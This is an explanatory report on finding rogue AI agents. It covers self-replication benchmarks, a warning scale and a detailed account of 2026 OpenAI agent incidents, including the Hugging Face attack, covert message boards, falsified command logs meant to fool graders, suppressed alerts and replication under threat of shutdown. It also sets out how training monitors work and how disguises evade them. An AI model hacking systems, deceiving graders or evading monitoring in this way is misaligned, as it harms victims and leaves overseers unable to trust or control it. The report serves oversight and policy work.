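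If a success doubles the population (κ = 1), the agents in this example lose a fifth of their number per round. If detection raised that to a quarter, the formula's critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Investigators could shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they removed copies faster than new ones appeared. This weakens the case for watching everyone, although a shrinking population can still do damage before it disappears.

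The inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling β to 0.07 would cut the critical size to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They assume the rate of loss stays constant as the population grows, although a large population is probably easier to notice. Their practical concern is that companies deploy far larger groups than they have tested. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

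### Testing the parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests agents for the abilities that replication would require, which it divides into obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there outside human control. Its 20 evaluations contain 65 individual tasks (one diagram caption gives 86), all run in an isolated environment, with outside services simulated where possible. A model that fails at an essential component probably cannot replicate. RepliBench does not test a complete escape, however, so a model that passes every component may still be unable to combine them.

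None of the seven frontier models in the first round could do all the tasks. For 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions, that was true for 9 groups. Allowing ten tries is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and in the real world any failure might alert somebody. All the models failed the simulated identity check for access to financial services, though the institute expected better image generation to improve their results.

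On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. Its assessment covers models released up to October 2025, so it predates the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

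### Testing the whole process

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to make complete copies of themselves. They defined replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device the system can access. They mainly chose models with downloadable weights, because a copy that depends on a company's server stops working when the company turns the server off. A trial succeeded if both the model and its agent program were running in the new location and responded to a greeting.

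Eleven systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two did so in seven trials, and a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, did so in three. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models on parts of the process and reported that the models could complete few of the key tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests understated the models' abilities because of the agent software the companies used.

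Their own test was also easy in some important ways. The instructions told each system to replicate and supplied the credentials for a new machine. This "machine" was a container (a walled-off software environment) on the same physical server as the original. Nobody was defending it, and the system did not have to pay for it. A copy had to run only long enough to answer the greeting, and the time limit was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

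Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would replicate without being told to. They put each of 21 agents in charge of a service on a cluster of machines and ran ten trials in each of two settings. In one, demand rose and the agent had to restore the service. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the service. The paper defines replication as installing a complete working copy on other machines, but the researchers counted a trial as a success if the agent started at least one new instance.

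The researchers also recorded how often an agent started more instances than it needed. When demand rose, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct did this in every trial and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both always succeeded in starting new instances. When the automated process was shutting instances down, Claude Sonnet 4 started more than it needed in 90 percent of trials. The researchers conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

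That is a strong description of what happened, since the agents had access to the cluster and a human administrator would also respond to high demand by starting more instances. In the shutdown setting, the instructions called continuous availability the agent's "primary mission". The closed models ran on their companies' servers throughout, so their weights stayed there. Some comparisons rest on very few trials. The paper cites OpenAI's o4-mini as evidence that a threat of shutdown can override a ban on using cluster resources, but the model replicated in three trials out of ten instead of two and made too many copies in two instead of none.

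The experiment suggests that monitors would struggle to tell an agent trying to survive from one responding to heavy traffic, because the cluster's log would show much the same entries in both cases. An alarm triggered by every new instance would produce false positives wherever companies let software scale their services.

Later tests come closer to METR's scenario. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* combined a break-in with the installation of a complete working copy, which it says no earlier study had done. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model's offspring must also be able to reproduce and must inherit variations. Reproduction by the offspring matters because without it, the population stops growing once somebody shuts down the original.

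### Survival outside the laboratory

An escaped agent would have to keep control of its machines for weeks or months while their owners, the police and its developer looked for it, and none of these experiments measured whether an agent could do that. They also mostly measured capability, meaning whether a system can replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes this from propensity, which is whether a system seeks to replicate at all.

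In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it gave conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. None of the 19 studies scored high on external validity, which is how well results carry over to real conditions. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could score high, since researchers cannot, for example, release a self-replicating agent on the internet to see how long it lasts.

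### A warning scale and what outsiders can see

Since a direct experiment is out of the question, analysts can look for early signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and coordinating with other AI systems to circumvent human control
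- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that the designers did not intend
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The scale has five warning levels above Level 0, the normal state.

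| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production (ordinary use) |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
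| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and there is harm at scale |

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic agents at Level 2, but the definitions are loose enough to allow a different rating. One case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, combined unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The description of Level 4 includes three indicators in a single case, so this one belongs there if matching one element of the description is enough. It falls well short if a case must match the whole description, since the UK institute found no evidence of harm. It is also debatable whether that summer's incidents were production incidents, because the agents were being tested when they reached real systems.

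Outsiders can see some of the indicators much more easily than others. The target of a manipulation attempt may recognise it, as a software maintainer did in the British case. Users can notice deception if they check an agent's answers, and researchers can look for drift by repeating the same test on a public model every few months. Scheming and goal misgeneralization are harder to establish from outside, because the same act may be a plan, a mistake or a sensible reading of a bad instruction. To determine which it was, an investigator usually needs the instructions and the model's written reasoning, and these are held by the developer or the firm that deploys the agent.

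The level outsiders assign therefore depends on what companies disclose. The Institute for Security and Technology based its rating on accounts from Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and it asks what the agents' instructions were and who else was affected. It suggests that Hugging Face may have found the intrusion more easily because it uses AI in its own defences. A company without such defences might have had nothing to report. A low level on the scale can mean that agents are behaving well or that nobody has noticed or admitted their misbehaviour, and a company that reports its incidents will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

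Unauthorised acquisition of resources is the most useful sign for detecting METR's scenario from outside, because rogue agents need machines to run on even if they hide their goals. Unless those machines belong to a malicious operator, their owners and the cloud providers can look for unexplained use in their own logs and bills without reading anybody's conversations.

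## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed, and from which records

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly used other people's machines and websites without permission. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Agents also wrote thousands of messages on a German wiki and tried to break into public data sites in the United States and Australia. Many of their requests went through urlquery.net, a public service that checks web addresses for security threats. OpenAI ran the agents and could read what they wrote, so it had a much better chance of noticing than anyone searching for a hidden system. Even so, some activity went on for weeks before OpenAI stopped it, and outsiders were the first to make several incidents public.

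### The sequence of events

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, revealed the wiki activity, and Fortune (2026) reported the group's further findings. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Transluce, an AI research organisation, searched that scanning service's records. The following timeline is based on these investigations and on news reports.

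| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Somebody, possibly agents, sends bursts of requests for theme-park and Thai government data through urlquery |
| 6 March 2026 | More elaborate requests of the same kind begin |
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to an internal OpenAI server, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file, and a message board grows from such notes |
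| 24 May | Agents start posting on the German wiki |
| 25–28 May | Agents probe the University of New Mexico's digital library and the statistics site Data USA for weaknesses |
| 16 June | Posting on the wiki rises sharply |
| 20–21 June | Agents probe a site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 21–22 June | Apparent OpenAI staff view the wiki, and the agents almost stop posting |
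| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, but they let the test run continue |
| 4–5 July | The internal server fails late on 4 July; the next day staff find signs of a break-in and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
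| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses their role |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board in public |
| Early September | The Nightingale researchers' findings about the wiki become public |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents |
| 23 September | Transluce publishes its findings, and Australia's prime minister announces that OpenAI agents got into government websites |

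The 5 August date comes from Fortune (2026), which reported that OpenAI first mentioned the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Readers can use these dates to work out how long each activity lasted before OpenAI noticed it, and how much longer it took the public to find out.

| Activity | From first trace to OpenAI's first known notice | From that notice to public knowledge |
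|---|---|---|
| Internal message board | 14 days | 71 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days |
| Posts on the German wiki | 28 days | 10 to 11 weeks |
| Probing of the Australian institute | Not public | 95 days after the first trace |
| Requests through urlquery | Not public | 201 days after the trace of 6 March |

These delays are minimum estimates, because agents may have started before the earliest trace anyone has found. OpenAI reports only that an internal team saw the message board around the time of an event on 26 May, so the date of that discovery is approximate.

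OpenAI was quickest to disclose the one incident that a victim had already announced. It did not disclose the wiki incident for more than two months, and its August report on the Hugging Face attack did not explicitly mention the wiki.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert because something in the research network was checking other machines for open entry points. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They also saw that agents were using a server as a message board and a route through the network, although it was meant only to supply software packages. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

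The detector had worked, but the staff had an innocent explanation for the alarming record because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package server, staff found an unauthorised account and evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker. But OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. Testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

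OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false positive. Under this rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to pause. A mistaken pause delays OpenAI's research, so the company can tolerate many more false positives than a police force can.

Half an hour may still be too long. On 19 July an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. California's attorney general also points to a report by OpenAI in early October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).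 A developer therefore needs to keep its logs and alarms on systems that the agents cannot reach.

OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and it does not give a false-positive rate.

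Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and that roughly 1,200 of them, or about 1 to 6 percent, joined the main message board. At that base rate, more than nine in ten flags from the imaginary cloud provider's detector would have been correct, compared with about one in a thousand among the provider's customers. Agents presumably misbehave less in most test runs, so the share of correct flags would usually be lower. But the comparison suggests that such a monitor would be most accurate in a developer's own test runs, and also least intrusive, since the text it reads there comes from agents rather than customers.

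A developer can narrow the search further by looking first at long runs on tasks that no model has solved. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

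### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own servers and announced it on 16 July, before it had confirmed a link to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure and at first seemed unrelated. While investigating it, staff found that agents had been storing files in a user's account at a third company. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server.

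Comparing the two private lists identified the attacker within a day, and neither company had to search anything belonging to the public. This worked only because both companies had kept the relevant files and OpenAI was willing to ask.

### What the agents' transcripts could settle

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. They found that a single agent with an impossible task had started the main board, more than 50 others had joined within a few hours, and one agent later handed out hundreds of assignments. An outsider with only Hugging Face's logs would have seen an attack but could not have worked out how it came about.

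The transcripts left the agents' motive unclear. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents could already generate the correct answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

That belief led agents to research ways of falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully made it look as though it had run a different command, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, writes that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. But the finding by Wijk and colleagues is a reason not to rely on a single record of what an agent did,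 particularly one the agent can influence.

The investigators also faced limits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the origins of the behaviour in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another pressure, that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in at all. They stand by their findings and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

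### Finding agents in a wiki's edit history

The main German wiki, which is 25 years old, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, then received about 13,000 from agents in the week after 16 June. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the wiki to exchange answers, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the internet. The Nightingale researchers collected about 18,000 posts in all. They believe this group of agents was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

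The wiki's administrator was probably the first outsider to notice the agents, and was deleting pages in June while they tried to preserve them. The rise in traffic was publicly visible, but the wiki was abandoned and had few readers. Much of the text survived because the site saves every edit longer than 64 characters. The agents also used other sites with different retention rules, and the researchers could not recover some deleted pages.

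To work out who was running the agents, the Nightingale researchers combined several clues. Each has another possible explanation.

| Clue | What the researchers found | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen names | More than 3,700 names, some of which mention OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name |
| Addresses of the editors | 98.5 percent of about 17,000 edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure has many other customers |
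| Addresses of the readers | ChatGPT's page-reading tool usually requested a page within minutes of an edit | OpenAI's customers can use the tool too |
| Scale and task | Activity ran for six weeks and many agents received identical questions | A customer with a large budget could run a similar test |
| Timing | Addresses registered to OpenAI appeared on 21 June, and regular posting stopped on 22 June | OpenAI could have been shutting out a customer |

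The five clues are not independent, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. A large customer running OpenAI's models on Azure would explain nearly all of them. The researchers argued against that explanation mainly because of the cost, because they could not find the tasks in any public test, and because safeguards would probably have blocked some of the agents' actions in a commercial product. The public evidence therefore showed more strongly that the agents ran on OpenAI's models than that OpenAI was running the test itself. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

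The researchers still did not know whether the agents had been in training or under evaluation. They had only what the agents wrote on the sites, while OpenAI had the chains of thought that might explain it.

### Records of web scans

The service urlquery scans web pages that users submit and publishes many of the resulting reports. Cable and colleagues identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They rate the evidence as higher or moderate confidence, and place the November 2025 scans in the moderate group because those scans are simple and resemble the later activity mainly in the data targeted.

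The pattern is more distinctive from 6 March. When a request for Thai drug-enforcement statistics failed, the sender tried increasingly elaborate ways to get them. Thousands of requests from mid-April used the same technique and sought many of the same sources as the agents on the wiki. These requests fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity, which is good evidence of a common operator. Similar requests appeared as late as 16 September, so some agents may still have been using the service after OpenAI had promised improvements.

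In three cases, agents that could not retrieve data by ordinary means looked for security flaws in the site that held it. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the wiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing, but do not make that link for the University of New Mexico. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records would not show private scans. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so a developer that monitors only its cybersecurity tests would have missed these attempts.

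The Australian case has a second source. On the day Transluce published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported this as a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cable and colleagues think their findings probably overlap with the government's. But they found only unsuccessful attempts on a statistics agency, so the public scans can explain at most part of what Albanese described.

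### Volunteers with AI searchers

Within hours of the first news report about the wiki, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on Discord. By 10 September, the group claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

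Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and many have no independent confirmation. Volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company had run the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

An AI searcher is cheap and can read far more of the web than a person, but it has more chances to find accidental matches. The method also becomes less reliable once researchers publish the names and phrases that identify agents, because pranksters can then copy them and careful operators can avoid them. Matches from before publication are therefore much better evidence than later ones, so sites that record the time of each edit are particularly useful.

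### Whose privacy the search affected

The wiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, so people who visited for ordinary reasons were in the same records as the agents. Many of them probably did not know that their visits were public.

The Nightingale researchers tried to remove all personally identifiable information before releasing their data. They left out human traffic, except for moderators deleting agents' posts, and set up a copy of the wiki so that readers could examine the messages without leaving their addresses on the original site.

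OpenAI's staff received less protection. The researchers reported 13 addresses from blocks registered to the company, with browsing patterns that looked human, and attributed another 42 to employees because the behaviour was similar. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a link to the company than registration, which is strong evidence, and some of the 42 may belong to people unconnected to OpenAI. Identifying a person from an address would also require further records.

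Publishing the visits was defensible, because they are the main public evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki on 21 June, and the public interest is in what the company knew, not which employee was reading. The researchers could have made the same point with only the 13 registered addresses and the dates.

Compared with the surveillance that Bostrom describes, these searches exposed few people. The researchers used records that were already public and needed no power to compel anyone. But the same techniques, such as searching the web for reused nicknames, turns of phrase and hours of activity, can connect a dissident's anonymous accounts as easily as an agent's. With an AI doing the searching, this takes less work for anyone, whatever their reason.

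### Negligence and the word "rogue"

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. He dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok".

OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards to test its models, saw agents get around their restrictions in May, and let a suspicious run continue in June. In its defence, the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and measuring a model's full hacking ability requires removing some safeguards. That need explains why OpenAI ran the test, but not why it resumed testing on 7 July before it understood what the agents had been doing.

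Negligence and rogue behaviour can occur together. The agents did things OpenAI had forbidden, and OpenAI could have done more to prevent or notice them. Whether the incidents are described as negligence or as rogue behaviour affects who has to be monitored. Governments have a reason to search everywhere if escaped AI could come from anywhere. But if the problem is a company that fails to act on its own alarms, the natural remedy is to require that company to keep logs, investigate alerts and report what it finds. Nothing in these incidents would have required a government to inspect the accounts of ordinary internet users.

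### What developers have to disclose

OpenAI's disclosures of 16 September were the first under a new framework. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, say it includes a process for reporting safety problems internally. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". The framework improves on the silence about the wiki, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

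California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the state, OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That is far more than the company had disclosed in September, or than the Institute for Security and Technology could have known about when it assigned its warning level in August. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent, has published a technical report and has commissioned an independent one. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

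The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. It accuses OpenAI of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Bonta is asking a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, though a court might count violations differently. The order and the loss of profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

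At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, according to the Associated Press. Their complaints concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users, so they would do little to expose agent incidents.

Other companies also disclose slowly. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, compiled by the security company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24 percent of cases and named the exact model and version in 12 percent. Manifold sells AI security, but its median probably understates the delay, because the list cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed. If California's figure is right, OpenAI alone has had more incidents than Manifold lists for the whole industry,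 although the two counts may define incidents differently.

A legal deadline for disclosure would have to specify the event from which it is counted. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face one day after it understood what had happened, but 24 days after the alert of 27 June, which concerned earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test. A deadline counted from full understanding would give companies a reason not to investigate, while one counted from the first alert would produce many reports of false alarms. A short confidential notice soon after a serious alert, followed by a public account once the facts are clear, would largely avoid both problems.

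The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, and whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they began with a narrower investigation. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies should often warn affected customers before the public. Warning customers first makes sense if the flaw has not yet been fixed.

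Such duties need not expose much private information, but the agents' records do contain some. At Hugging Face, agents copied private data and credentials, which would appear in the transcripts investigators read. Investigators should therefore use redacted copies wherever they can.

In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations (METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire) access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and that public reports will follow. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This would cover the stage that OpenAI excluded from the August investigation. If the training data includes customers'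 conversations, the arrangement will need rules about who may read them.

### If the operator had been hidden

All these agents ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. Once its staff understood the problem, they could stop the tests, delete the accounts the agents had created and lock away the model's weights. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. Nobody could take these steps against a rogue deployment on a malicious operator's own machines.

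A hidden operator would also leave fewer public traces. OpenAI's agents wrote on a wiki because their developer had tried to prevent them from communicating. An operator who wanted agents to cooperate would give them a private channel. Several of the clues that pointed to OpenAI depended on OpenAI being a known company, with registered offices and a published list of the IP addresses its tools use.

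Victims' records are the evidence most likely to remain. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and could have done so if a criminal group had launched the agents. But it confirmed the source by comparing findings with OpenAI, the company responsible. A criminal group would not cooperate in this way, so the victim might learn how the attack happened but never who was behind it.

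## Customer checks and usage alarms at cloud providers and chip makers

A criminal group that wants to run AI agents but has no data centre must rent chips or hijack someone else's. If it rents them, the cloud provider may be the only outsider who knows anything about the group. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, examines how governments could use this position, including whether providers could verify customers' identities, classify workloads (the jobs customers run) and measure the total compute each customer uses.

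### What a provider can see without reading a customer's data

A cloud provider normally knows the name on an account and how the customer pays. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can measure how much power those chips draw and how much data moves in and out. None of this requires reading the customer's files or messages.

The number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental limit how much computing the customer can do. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that from October 2023 to January 2025 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A customer with 750 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need more than four years to reach that total, even at full speed. Billing records alone would therefore be enough to rule out nearly every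 customer. A customer with 50,000 such chips could pass the threshold in under a month, but billing records would not show whether it was training a model or just running a popular chatbot.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to check who their large customers are, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time to cover high-risk frontier development while burdening other developers as little as possible. Egan and Heim concede that the scheme would not address every risk from AI. It would do little about a lone agent that costs $75 a day, whose compute use would fall far below any such threshold. It also identifies only the person who opened the account, so if an intruder uses stolen credentials, the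 provider will have the victim's name on record.

### How training differs from inference

In each training step, the model produces an output (the forward pass), a program works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and the program then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and a meter can measure the extra energy this uses.

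In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls regularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that these joint peaks left about 3 percent of the power supply spare during training, compared with about 21 percent during inference, because inference requests arrive at different times.

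In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider high numerical precision an unreliable sign of training rather than inference, because developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and the volume of data moving to and from the chip. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included AI training, chatbots, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from labelled examples distinguished AI training from the other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

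These readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls. A cloud customer who trains in secret normally cannot alter them, because the provider runs the underlying system, but a dishonest owner could invent readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip. From 930 five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. An inspector using this method would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

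A meter on the building's main supply is much easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows the rhythm of a training run even when its pace drifts. In five-minute observations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. However, the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger the program because it detects only the rhythm.

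### When the operator disguises the work

All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training as something else.

| Where the reading comes from | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.9 percent detected | 43 to 87 percent accuracy | A dishonest owner could falsify the readings |
| A probe on the chip's power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97 percent accuracy across three kinds of work | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule | Needs access to the building; tested on one chip |
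| A meter on the building's supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96 percent detected | As few as 27 percent of five-minute observations, but at least 87 percent of runs over a day | Simulated data only |

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and improved the detector. It was right 95.2 percent of the time on average against new kinds of disguise, or 92.2 percent including those that exploited knowledge of the detector itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the paper's 98.2 percent as the average for new kinds of disguise, which overstates how robust Rahman and Tajdari found the chip's own sensors to be.

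Disguising a training run makes it less efficient. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. The only method that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' meter did not slow the machines down, but in small experiments the model learned so much less from each step that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. Buying or renting two or three times as many chips also leaves further records.

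*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes a detector that learns what a customer's declared work looks like and flags anything that differs from it, without needing examples of training or of disguises. That should help against disguises nobody has thought of yet. It would probably also flag innocent changes, so it seems better suited to a company that runs the same service every day than to a university whose researchers constantly try new things.

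### What a flag would mean

More than 60 percent of the runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded were training, a far higher share than an inspector would face. If 10 of 10,000 clusters meant to run only inference were secretly training models, a detector with the paper's error rates would flag practically all of the 10 and about 306 innocent clusters, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

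Longer observation greatly reduces false alarms. At Kimpson and colleagues' 1 percent false-alarm rate, a program that judges each of a day's 288 five-minute periods separately would raise nearly three false alarms a day at every site. If it judges the whole day's readings at once, it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sites and still catches at least 87 percent of runs that use the disguise that is hardest to detect. In the same example, it would flag about 10 sites wrongly and 9 correctly. Inspectors could visit all 19, though error rates may be higher in a real data centre.

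Even a correct flag shows only that somebody is training a model, and nearly all training is legal. The flag is evidence of covert training only if the operator has declared a different use or is required to report training. Workload classification is also little help in detecting autonomous replication, because copies of an escaped model run inference and would look much like an ordinary chatbot service.

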